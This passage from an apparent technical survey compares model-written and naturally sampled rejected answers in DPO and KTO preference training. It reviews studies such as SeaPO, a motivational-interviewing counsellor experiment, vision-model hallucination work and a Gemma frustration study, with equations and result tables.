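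### Inserting errors into good answers

SeaPO applied similar reasoning to stronger models in 2025. It gives the model in training a good answer and instructs it to insert a correctness error (such as a wrong fact or calculation), a logic error (such as a contradiction or unsupported conclusion), or a hallucination (an invented detail). The good answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models.

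They also wanted the errors to resemble real mistakes, so they don't hold the pure contrast view. But they chose the three categories from general experience with language models, without measuring how often the trained model made each kind of error.

*SeaPO* trains with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. KTO gives each answer an implied reward, which is the same as in DPO apart from the factor $\beta$. Training pushes the rewards of good answers above a reference point and those of bad answers below it. The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and feel losses more strongly. Using DPO instead made little difference here. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 across the tests with KTO and 69.4 with DPO.

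As a baseline, the researchers trained the same models with UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected answers. The table shows selected scores.

| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary rejected answers | Answers with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH (competition mathematics) | 47.2 | 46.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 67.5 | 59.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
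| Llama3-8B, MATH | 28.0 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama3-8B, BBH | 68.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama3-8B, TruthfulQA | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B improved a lot in mathematics and truthfulness and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Llama3-8B's average rose from 57.3 to 60.9, but that average includes TruthfulQA twice, under two scoring rules. On the other five tests, its average fell from 62.6 to 61.0.

SeaPO's gains on TruthfulQA may not carry over fully to the answers a model writes itself, which is where natural failures occur. The version of the test used here gives the model true and false answers and scores it on which ones it assigns higher probability. SeaPO trains a model to give low probability to false text that it is shown, which is close to what the test measures.

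The ordinary rejected answers came from other models, including Vicuna and Llama. SeaPO's results therefore show that answers with inserted errors can work better as rejected answers than other models' answers do. The researchers never trained on the model's own natural failures, so the results don't show whether inserted errors work better than those.

#### Which errors helped

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tested each kind of error separately. Hallucinations produced the best average, at 69.9, followed by logic errors at 69.1 and correctness errors at 68.3. An equal mix of all three reached 70.2. An instruction to make the answer worse without naming a kind of error reached 68.5, so most of the gain over the original 64.3 did not depend on naming error types.

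Training against one kind of error didn't reliably fix the corresponding weakness. Correctness errors include miscalculations, yet training on them alone lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 72.5 to 69.6. Training on hallucinations raised it to 74.4, and training on an even mix of correctness and logic errors raised it to 79.8. The best MATH score came from the instruction that named no error. If each written error taught the model to avoid the same error in its own work, the scores would probably match the error types more closely.

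The size of the model that inserted the errors affected the score. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 when it wrote its own bad answers, 71.0 when a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote them, and 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model did. Skill at inserting errors seems to have mattered more than whether the trained model wrote them itself.

#### How bad the answers should be

Worse answers made better training data, as the contrast view might suggest, but only up to a point. The researchers asked for answers with minor, moderate, major or critical errors, where a critical answer is almost entirely wrong. The resulting averages were 66.4, 67.4, 68.5 and 64.4, respectively. Training with critical errors left the model almost exactly where it started.

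Even the useful bad answers weren't bad overall. A larger Qwen model, acting as a judge, gave the ordinary rejected answers an average quality score of 6.87 and the answers with inserted errors an average between 6.65 and 6.91, depending on the error type. But when asked specifically about logic errors, the same judge found them in 45,815 of the altered answers and only 11,249 of the ordinary ones. SeaPO therefore creates quite a narrow contrast by inserting particular errors into text that otherwise keeps the quality of a good answer, rather than asking for a bad answer from scratch.

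### The argument that chosen answers matter more

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives another reason not to worry much about realism. It argues that the trained model's performance depends largely on the quality of the chosen answers, and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect.

The argument starts from the model that DPO would produce if it could minimize its loss perfectly. For a given prompt, let $\pi^+(y)$ be the probability that $y$ appears as a chosen answer, and $\pi^-(y)$ the probability that it appears as a rejected one. Assume that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the data then contain pairs that favour $a$ in proportion to $\pi^+(a)\pi^-(b)$, and pairs that favour $b$ in proportion to $\pi^+(b)\pi^-(a)$. The loss is lowest when the gap between their implied rewards equals the log of the ratio of these proportions:

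$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{\pi^+(a)\,\pi^-(b)}{\pi^+(b)\,\pi^-(a)}.$$

A reward of $\log(\pi^+(y)/\pi^-(y))$, plus any constant, satisfies this for every pair. Putting it into DPO's definition of the implied reward gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If an answer almost never appears among the chosen ones, its ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is tiny whether it makes up 5% or 20% of the rejected answers. Two quite different sets of rejected answers can therefore lead to similar models. The chosen answers are harder to replace because they determine where the ratio is high.

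But the same formula gives a reason to care about resemblance, because the choice of rejected answers matters little only if they cover the failures in question. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a natural failure makes up 0.1% of the chosen answers. Before rescaling, DPO multiplies its probability by 0.01 if it makes up 10% of the rejected answers, but by 10 if it makes up only 0.01% of them because the model that wrote them rarely produced this mistake.

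The independence assumption also excludes some of the methods discussed here. When a model turns a good answer into a bad one, as in SeaPO, the rejected answer depends heavily on the chosen one. A real network also can't adjust every answer separately, so training on one answer changes the probability of similar ones.

#### Fresh samples as rejected answers

A second theorem concerns training in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model supplies a fresh rejected answer each time. For small $\beta$, DPO then becomes almost the same as imitating the chosen answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reason is that the rejected answer contributes a term close to

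$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

This average is zero because a model's probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain imitation of the same chosen answers.

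The result applies when every sample becomes a rejected answer, including the good ones. It doesn't apply to sampled negatives in the strict sense, where developers keep only the bad answers. If $B(x)$ is again the set of bad answers to prompt $x$, the average over those answers alone is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in B(x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B(x)\mid x),$$

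which is the direction that raises the model's total chance of failing. Training against natural failures moves the model the opposite way, so they do carry a useful signal.

#### The experiments

To test the main claim, the researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they always chose the best answer and rejected progressively better ones instead of the worst, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 36.5 to 34.5, 34.2 and then 33.6. When they always rejected the worst answer and chose progressively better ones, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5. The quality of the chosen answer clearly mattered more than the quality of the rejected one.

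These results count against the contrast view too. In another experiment, the researchers kept the chosen answers identical and varied only how much worse the rejected ones were. The larger gap raised scores by 0.8 to 1.4 points. If rejected answers matter so little, a developer gains almost nothing from making them more clearly worse or more realistic.

One of the paper's own findings suggests that rejected answers can matter quite a lot. When 10% of the data used rejected answers sampled from the model being trained, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a bigger change than the difference between using the worst rejected answers and the best. With low-quality chosen answers, the gain was only about two points. So the source of the rejected answers mattered more than how bad they were, at least when the chosen answers were good. No model in these experiments was told to answer badly, so they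 compare natural answers from different sources and don't test answers written to be bad.

### Two comparisons of "synthetic" and "real" negatives

Some studies compare "synthetic" with "real" negatives directly, but the words have different meanings in each.

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that operate computers. The critic is given a screenshot, the task and a proposed action, such as a click, and judges whether the action is correct. The researchers made wrong actions by altering correct ones from existing recordings by rule. They repeated clicks, stopped tasks too early, typed before selecting a text box or clicked on the wrong button. Here "synthetic" means that a program made the error, and "real" means that GPT-4o judged an existing action to be wrong.

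After training on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 synthetic errors, the critic reached 60.0% accuracy on actions that human experts had checked. With the same number of errors picked by GPT-4o, it reached 55.4%, below the untrained model's 58.3%. Wu and colleagues blame wrong labels, which is plausible because GPT-4o was right on only 62.2% of the same test.

This is about as close as the evidence comes to the contrast argument in its original form. Artificial errors that were certain to be wrong worked better for training the critic than natural errors picked out by a weak judge. The test actions were a model's own proposals, so the critic had to recognize natural failures. But the test has only 738 items, and the critic trained on artificial errors judged only about 13 more of them correctly than the untrained model did. The artificial errors also came from fixed rules based on known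 weaknesses of such agents, and a model told to invent mistakes might choose different ones.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, trained models to write book reviews in a particular user's style. In the standard DPO setup, the chosen answer was the user's own review. The "real" rejected answers were other people's reviews, and the "synthetic" ones were ordinary language model outputs. Nobody asked that model to write badly, so the "synthetic" answers are closer to sampled negatives than to answers written to be bad.

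The results were mixed. Standard DPO did better with other people's reviews, scoring 0.360 on a measure of word overlap with the user's actual review, against 0.332 with model outputs. DICE, a method that selects pairs by implied reward, did better with model outputs, at 0.339 against 0.302. For the selection methods Jin and colleagues proposed, which source did better depended on the measure. They conclude that generated answers can replace real reviews under their method. That may be right, but it is little evidence about answers written to be bad.

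### When the contrast is too strong

If a reliable label were all that mattered, the best training pair would be the best available answer and the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled many answers to each prompt from the model in training, scored them with a reward model, and then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

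Performance on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. It fell even though more samples should make the contrast between the best and worst answers clearer, because the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse.

The rejected answers were responsible. Xiao and colleagues kept the best of 400 samples as the chosen answer and varied only the rejected one:

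| Score of the rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

The bottom rows support part of the contrast view, since a rejected answer that is nearly as good as the chosen one teaches the model little. But the exact size of the gap hardly matters across a wide range between those rows and the worst answer. Rejecting an average answer worked almost as well as rejecting a clearly poor one, and much better than rejecting the worst.

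Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop at the extreme to overfitting. Pairs of the best and worst answers gave the lowest training loss of the combinations they tracked, but the resulting models performed worse on new prompts. The two answers in such a pair are easy to tell apart, so a model can lower the loss by learning whatever is peculiar to the worst answers. In a normal distribution, the lowest of 400 samples lies about three standard deviations below the mean, and an answer that far out is hardly typical of how the model fails.

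This seven-point effect of the rejected answer is larger than any *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found by varying rejected quality. The difference may come from how extreme the answers were, since that study ranked only five per prompt. All of Xiao and colleagues' answers were natural samples, so their result doesn't apply directly to answers written to be bad. But a developer who asks a model for a terrible answer may well get pairs that are just as easy to separate. SeaPO's almost entirely wrong answers fit that pattern, since they brought practically no improvement.

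## The view that only the model's own failures change its behaviour

Xiao and colleagues found that very bad rejected answers can lower the training loss while making the model worse on new prompts, even when the model produced those answers itself. Supporters of the second view expect a similar problem with bad answers written for training in general. They argue that if a model would almost never have given an answer, making that answer even rarer doesn't change its behaviour.

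### How the loss can fall while the output stays the same

Suppose a written negative has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, which means that the model would give exactly that answer about 4 times in $10^{18}$. Training lowers the log-probability to −60 and leaves the chosen answer's probability alone. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap between the two implied rewards is now

$$0.1\times\big[0-(-60+40)\big]=2.$$

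The loss on this pair drops from $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(2)=0.127$. The pair counts as correct in the reward accuracy, and its weight in the DPO gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.12, so it has little effect on later steps. Every measure a developer is likely to watch indicates that the model has learned from the pair, even though training directly removed a probability of only about 4 in $10^{18}$.

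This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any long answer is improbable. If a model writes a hundred words, each with a 67% chance of coming next, the whole answer also has a log-probability of about −40. A sampled negative can therefore be as improbable as a written one.

Suppose a sampled answer goes wrong at a word to which the model gave a probability of 30%. Cutting that to 3% changes what the model writes more than a quarter of the time it reaches this point. In a written negative, the wrong word might have had a probability of only 0.1%, and the same tenfold cut changes less than one case in a thousand. Both cuts widen the reward gap by the same amount, $0.1\times\log 10\approx0.23$, so DPO rewards both equally.

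### What happens to the other answers

The arithmetic so far ignores the effect that training on one answer has on similar answers. If a written negative contains an invented citation, training against it could make invented citations rarer everywhere, including in answers that otherwise look nothing like it. The view that only real failures count depends on this effect not spreading far, which is an empirical question.

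The other complication is that the lost probability may go to answers outside the training data. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. When they used DPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a small sample of UltraFeedback, the probability of both answers fell, and that of the rejected one fell faster. Cho and colleagues conclude that the lost probability moved to answers outside the training data.

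That must be true arithmetically, but the two exact answers had almost no probability to begin with. The shift matters only if similar answers also lost probability, which the researchers think is likely but did not measure. They also made 100 passes through the data, far more than developers normally do.

A small calculation shows where displaced probability can end up. Suppose that at some point in a rejected answer the model gives 70% to word A, 29.9% to word B and 0.1% to word C, and the rejected answer continues with C. The model computes these probabilities from a score $z$ for each word, with $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_C$ changes the scores by

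$$\Delta z_C=-\eta\,(1-p_C),\qquad \Delta z_j=+\eta\,p_j\quad\text{for the other words}.$$

The words that were already likely get the biggest boost. With $\eta=1$, A rises from 70% to 78% and B falls to 22%. Lowering the probability of a word the model almost never used has made its most likely word even more likely, and if A is the natural failure, training has strengthened it.

The calculation assumes that training can move each score separately, and it applies only after the two answers have diverged. Where the chosen and rejected answers continue the same text with different words, the update for the chosen word cancels the boost to all the others. Minimal edits such as Weaver's therefore avoid the effect at the first changed word, but not necessarily after it.

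The remedy in *Rethinking DPO* is to limit how much the rejected answer can contribute to the loss. The main version of the formula uses the average of the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities for the rejected answer, and this average can never fall below half its starting value. In the example with log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the gap could then grow to at most $0.1\times\log 2\approx0.07$, and the loss could not go below 0.66 unless the chosen answer became more likely. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this change raised the small model's score from 25.3 to 27.2 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 72.7 to 74.3. The gains are small, and the data included no answers that a model wrote badly on purpose.

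### Where the view comes from

People who hold this view often trace it to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments varied how recently the model in training had produced the answers it learned from. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely gave, and fresh samples clearly helped. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model gave all the time, and freshness made hardly any difference. Fresh samples also did better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model built to imitate human preferences.

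This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. The fresh samples included good answers as well as bad ones, so the experiments don't show what fresh bad answers contribute. Tajwar and colleagues also found that a "negative gradient", their term for any part of the training that makes particular answers less likely, improved results even with a fixed dataset and no fresh samples. They recommend it especially when the preference data is very different from what the starting model produces. That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that off-policy rejected answers do nothing.

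In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro invent mathematics problems with solutions, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B on them. They sampled solutions from each fine-tuned model and used the model's own wrong solutions as rejected answers. A program identified the wrong solutions by comparing final answers.

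DPO on pairs made by simply matching correct solutions with wrong ones was no better than the fine-tuning that came before it, and adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent it from doing harm. The rejected answers were all natural failures of the model being trained, as the view requires, but training on these pairs still did not help.

What did work was finding the step at which each solution went wrong. For every step in a wrong solution, the researchers had the model finish the problem from there several times and estimated $Q$, the chance of still reaching the right answer. They then compared each step with the one before it:

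$$A(\text{step } i)=Q(\text{step } i)-Q(\text{step } i-1).$$

If the model succeeds 60% of the time after the second step but only 5% of the time after the third, the third step has a value of −0.55 and is probably where the solution failed. In practice, the researchers skipped the subtraction, cut each wrong solution off after the first step with the lowest $Q$, and used the shortened solution as the rejected answer. Training on such pairs improved results as much as ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions improved results as much as doubling the number of problems.

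According to Setlur and colleagues, whole-solution pairs fail because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of those steps along with that of the mistake. On this evidence, natural failures can be very useful, but the training also has to locate the error within them. When a method inserts one error into a good answer, the error's location is known from the start. Setlur and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.

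### The counselling experiment

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) make the most direct comparison of written and sampled negatives in *Rolling With Resistance*. They trained language models to act as counsellors in motivational interviewing, which helps people change habits such as drinking or smoking. Clients often argue for staying as they are, which practitioners call sustain talk. The counsellor is then supposed to "roll with resistance" by reflecting the client's position and respecting their right to decide, while keeping the possibility of change in the conversation.

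Counsellors can mishandle a client's resistance in two opposite ways. They can capitulate, dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable, or become confrontational, pursuing it by arguing, warning or giving orders. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each reply from 0 to 3 on goal persistence (whether it keeps the change in view) and on relational attunement (whether it respects the client and responds to what they said). A reply counts as rolling with resistance if it scores at least 2 on both. A capitulating reply scores below 2 only on persistence, a confrontational reply only on attunement, and a reply classed as a collapse on both.

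They took 452 moments of sustain talk from transcripts of demonstration sessions and set aside 142, on separate topics, for testing. Before any training, they sampled replies from three models under an ordinary counselling prompt, and an AI judge sorted the replies. The table gives the failure profiles as percentages of each model's replies.

| Model | Rolls with resistance | Confrontation | Capitulation | Collapse |
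|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | 34.8 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 | 60.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 |

All three models usually failed by pushing too hard and seldom by giving in.

#### Written against sampled negatives

Chen and colleagues produced the written negatives by telling a different, stronger model to play a flawed counsellor. In the instruction for confrontation, they asked for someone "plausibly well-meaning" and ruled out cartoonish hostility, so they were already trying to make the failures realistic. The sampled negatives were the trained model's own replies that the judge classed as failures.

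With written negatives alone, reward accuracy on Qwen3 reached nearly 80%, but the model's replies hardly changed. A judge from another model family compared each new reply with the original model's reply to the same client, so a 50% win rate means no difference. After training against written confrontation, the new replies won 48.2% of comparisons on goal persistence and 54.2% on attunement. After training against written capitulation, they won 48.2% and 49.6%. None of these figures is reliably different from 50%.

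After the researchers added sampled confrontation, the figures moved to 40% on persistence and 61% on attunement. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast as in the worked example. They say that training on written negatives widened the reward gap by making replies that Qwen3 already avoided even less likely, and that only training on its own failures could change its behaviour.

This isn't strong evidence, because the training settings also changed between the two runs. The run with written negatives went through the data once, while the later runs went through it three times at twice the learning rate. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report the same 48.2% and 54.2% and blame them on an update that was too small. The experiment can't separate their two explanations for this result. The high reward accuracy doesn't help separate them either, because a tiny update can put most pairs in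 the right order without visibly changing what the model writes.

The written negatives also came from another model, so even a clean difference might reflect which model wrote them rather than the instruction to fail. A fairer test would have Qwen3 write its own bad replies and then train it on them with the later settings.

#### What the sampled negatives changed

Training against real confrontation changed the models' behaviour without clearly improving it. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons the trained model won against its original version, averaged over three training runs.

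| Model | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models became less persistent, and Qwen2.5 showed no improvement to offset this. In one test case, a client said they only have five or six beers over an evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The trained version said "That's a good point" and did not pursue the matter.

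The rejected replies help to explain this. In one training pair, the confrontational counsellor tells the client to set a date for quitting and look into an inpatient programme. That reply is overbearing but keeps to the goal, and DPO made the whole reply less likely. Some of the lost probability seems to have gone to replies that give in, which is the opposite failure. Qwen3 did better with a single sentence in the prompt and no training, reaching 81% on attunement and 45% on persistence, though the persistence figure is not reliably below 50%.

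Training against capitulation had almost no effect on Qwen3, which won 52% of comparisons on persistence and 53% on attunement. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's failure profile determines what this kind of training can achieve, since a model that rarely capitulates has little capitulation for training to reduce.

The other two models add little support for that conclusion. They capitulated so rarely that the researchers could build only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama, compared with 700 and 310 for confrontation. With 16 pairs per update, three passes over 20 pairs amount to about six updates, which would probably have little effect whatever the pairs contained. Even so, Llama became slightly less persistent. The results for confrontation also don't closely match how often each model confronted clients. Qwen2.5 did so more than twice as often as Llama, yet both lost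 almost the same amount of persistence.

All these figures depend on AI judges and single replies. Three people with counselling training checked a sample, and their majority agreed with the judge on which reply was more persistent in 76% of cases that weren't ties. They often disagreed with each other about persistence, so the measure is rough, but the drop appeared in all nine training runs.

### Injected errors in image descriptions

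Researchers who work on image models have made a similar argument about hallucinations. A common method gives GPT a correct description of an image and has it add objects that aren't there. In *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues object that the model being trained would not necessarily make the errors GPT invents, and conclude that such data can't improve it. Their method, SIMA, has the model answer each question about an image twice, once by always taking the most likely next word and once with some randomness. The same model then judges which answer is closer to a reference answer, and the other is used as the rejected answer in training.

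Before this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 50.8% of its descriptions. The figure fell to 48.4% after training with POVID, which uses descriptions with injected errors as the rejected answers, and to 40.9% after training with SIMA.

This comparison doesn't clearly favour the model's own failures, because most of SIMA's advantage appears only when the chosen answer also comes from the model. Wang and colleagues also tried using the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. This is close to POVID with sampled negatives in place of injected errors, though POVID also uses noisy images. It scored 47.3%, only about a point better than POVID, and did worse on a hallucination benchmark scored by GPT, at 2.00 against POVID's 2.28.

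#### Why the chosen answer may matter more

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, offer a theory that fits this result. (They are not the team behind RLCD.) It starts from the penalty in preference training for moving away from the reference model. That penalty contains the term

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

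for each answer $y$. If the reference model gives an answer a probability close to zero and the trained model gives it a noticeable one, the term becomes extremely large. They conclude that a model can never learn a chosen answer that is strictly off-policy.

"Never" is too strong, because a language model gives even very unlikely answers a nonzero probability. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, and training raises its probability to 10%. The term is then about $0.1\times(40-2.3)\approx3.8$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is about 0.38. Since only a tenth of the model's answers would benefit, the new answer's reward has to exceed the usual one by about 3.8 to outweigh the penalty. In the Bradley–Terry model, this means people would prefer the new answer about 98% of the time. That is a demanding threshold, but some corrections of plain errors could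 meet it.

Their second argument is more practical and mirrors the example of the rejected answer. Raising an improbable chosen answer's log-probability from −60 to −40 also widens the reward gap by 2, after which the pair has little further effect on DPO training. The model will still almost certainly not give that answer. To check this, the researchers looked at 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. Plain DPO barely changed the average probability of the words in those answers.

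This theory is mainly about chosen answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues object, as SIMA's developers do, that errors injected into rejected answers don't come from the model, so training on them does little to reduce the errors the model itself makes.

Their method, OPA-DPO, has the model describe an image and GPT-4V correct the mistakes with as few changes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the corrected answers and the reference answers more likely, so they are no longer off-policy. DPO begins after this step, with the model's original answers as the rejected ones. The next table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, after training with this and other methods.

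| Method | Rejected answers | Chosen answers | Training examples | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 34.7% |
| POVID | Correct answers with injected errors | Reference answers | 17,000 | 34.3% |
| HALVA | Correct answers with injected errors | Reference answers | 21,500 | 32.2% |
| HA-DPO | The model's own | Corrected by GPT-4 | 6,000 | 35.6% |
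| RLAIF-V | The model's own | The model's own | 16,000 | 16.2% |
| OPA-DPO without the fine-tuning step | The model's own | Reference and corrected answers | 4,800 | 22.6% |
| OPA-DPO | The model's own | Reference and corrected answers, after fine-tuning | 4,800 | 11.6% |

Injected errors did badly, as the view predicts. But HA-DPO used the model's own answers as the rejected ones and did no better than no training. The fine-tuning step nearly halved OPA-DPO's hallucinations without changing the rejected answers. Fine-tuning can't explain this result alone, since without DPO it gave 23.2%. The methods also differ in their data and loss functions, and no comparison in the table changes only the rejected answers. The table is therefore better evidence for on-policy chosen answers than for on-policy rejected ones.

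Some of OPA-DPO's improvement came from mentioning fewer objects, which left fewer chances to be wrong. The trained model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in the images, compared with 51.6% for the original model.

### A small number of real failures

A study of Google's Gemma models shows that a few natural failures can change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B often wrote replies that read as distressed when users kept rejecting its answers. Some replies apologised repeatedly, and others turned into capital letters and crying emojis. A judge model rated each reply's frustration from 0 to 10, and 35% of Gemma's replies scored 5 or more.

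Soligo and colleagues built 280 preference pairs from number puzzles that have no solution. The rejected replies were ones Gemma had written in their evaluations without being asked to sound upset. To get the chosen replies, they added reassuring sentences to the user's messages, kept only Gemma's calmest answers, and removed the reassurance before training. One pass of DPO cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over to factual questions and everyday requests, and scores on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't fall.

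The rejected replies seem to have mattered, because fine-tuning on 650 calm replies alone did not reduce frustration. However, that fine-tuning used different settings and also made the model wordier.

Most of the rejected replies were mild. Two thirds scored 3 on the frustration scale, and only 33 of the 280 scored 5 or more. Training against mild irritation on puzzles nevertheless almost eliminated severe outbursts on other topics. This result supports using natural failures, but it also weakens the case for making negatives closely resemble real failures, because the rejected replies didn't have to match the worst failures in topic or severity. Training against written negatives might generalise in the same way, but this study didn't include any.

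Training taught Gemma to avoid becoming extremely distressed, but not to recover once it was. When the researchers had the trained model continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more.

### Finding enough real failures

Training only on natural failures requires recognizing them first, and each successful method here had help with that. Setlur and colleagues had known answers to their mathematics problems, SIMA gave its judge a reference answer, and OPA-DPO relied on GPT-4V. Counselling has no answer key, and two AI judges at first agreed poorly about whether a reply kept the goal alive. Their agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, only after Chen and colleagues made them quote the words that kept it alive. Without such help, sampled pairs have the noisy labels that led RLCD's developers to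 use written negatives.

Yang, Luo and colleagues raise a further problem with RLAIF-V, which samples both answers from one model. If the model nearly always hallucinates a fork beside a plate, both descriptions will include the fork, and the pair can't teach the model to leave it out. The model's most consistent failures are therefore the hardest to train away without corrections from another source.

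Rare failures are even harder to collect. If a model gives one dangerous answer per 10,000 requests, collecting 280 of them, as many as Soligo and colleagues used, takes about 2.8 million samples. A judge that catches every dangerous answer but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 28,000 harmless answers along with the 280 dangerous ones, so about 99% of the supposed failures would be mislabelled. Examples were scarce even for capitulation, which occurred in 3.4% of Qwen2.5's replies but yielded only 20 pairs.

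Developers can make natural failures more common without asking the model to fail. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth as users kept rejecting its answers, so developers could collect many bad replies using prompts that a real user might send. But they have to know what triggers the failure. If nobody has yet triggered a serious failure, a written negative may be the only example available.

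## The view that realistic failures can be written on purpose

Supporters of the third view agree that many written negatives teach a model little, but they attribute this to how the negatives are written. A model that is simply told to answer badly tends to produce an unrealistic answer, such as one with an absurd error or a statement that the answer is wrong. If better instructions, filters and examples of real errors can prevent this, developers can still use written negatives for failures that are too rare to collect.

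### Instructions that forbid tells

Research on search suggests what makes a written negative poor. To train a search model, developers need documents that seem relevant to a query but don't answer it, and they sometimes have a language model write them. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) compared good and bad examples of these documents. Generic, encyclopedic content appeared in 88.8% of the bad examples and 63.8% of the good ones. The bad examples also tended to follow a template, which made them more uniform and formal than real documents. The good ones more often gave the wrong name or time, so a specific mistake seems to work better than vague text.

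Developers now write rules against such features into their prompts. *SALUTE* (2026), which adapts language models to questions about defence, prompts for a fluent answer with one or two subtle faults of a given type, such as a slight confusion about which organisation does what. The answer must be between 60% and 120% as long as the good one and must not state that it is intentionally wrong. The length rule matters because a model can learn to prefer long answers if the bad ones are always short. The prompt in *SeaPO* also bans notes and explanations, but it includes the instruction to "clearly incorporate the specified error", which may encourage exaggeration.

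*LegalDrill* (2026) has a stronger model play a confused student who reasons about a contract and reaches the wrong conclusion. The prompt includes a summary of errors from an earlier evaluation, and the "student" must not mention that summary or announce the mistake.

Written errors seem more realistic when they match the form of good answers. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which studies models that reason about audio, reports only a small gap in likelihood between written and sampled errors when the written errors followed the format and length of the good answers and the model had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning.

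Natural variety is harder to prescribe. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how people read chatbots' replies to false statements, considered having Gemini 3.5 Flash write or edit the replies. It used natural replies instead, because getting the exact behaviour while also matching the structure and varied phrasing of natural replies proved tricky. The replies were not meant for training, but written negatives need the same variety to look like real failures.

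### Writing one wrong step at a time

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *LiteSearch-VL*, describe a detailed method for writing realistic negatives. They trained two small models, versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to answer questions about images by searching the web. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then either uses a tool, such as a text search or a crop of the image, or gives its final answer.

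The researchers first fine-tuned both models on about 36,000 recorded sessions of a stronger agent. Collecting the small models' own mistakes would have used up most of the budget, so they had GPT-5 invent mistakes at the stronger agent's decision points. They used the agent's actual step as the chosen answer and GPT-5's wrong step as the rejected one.

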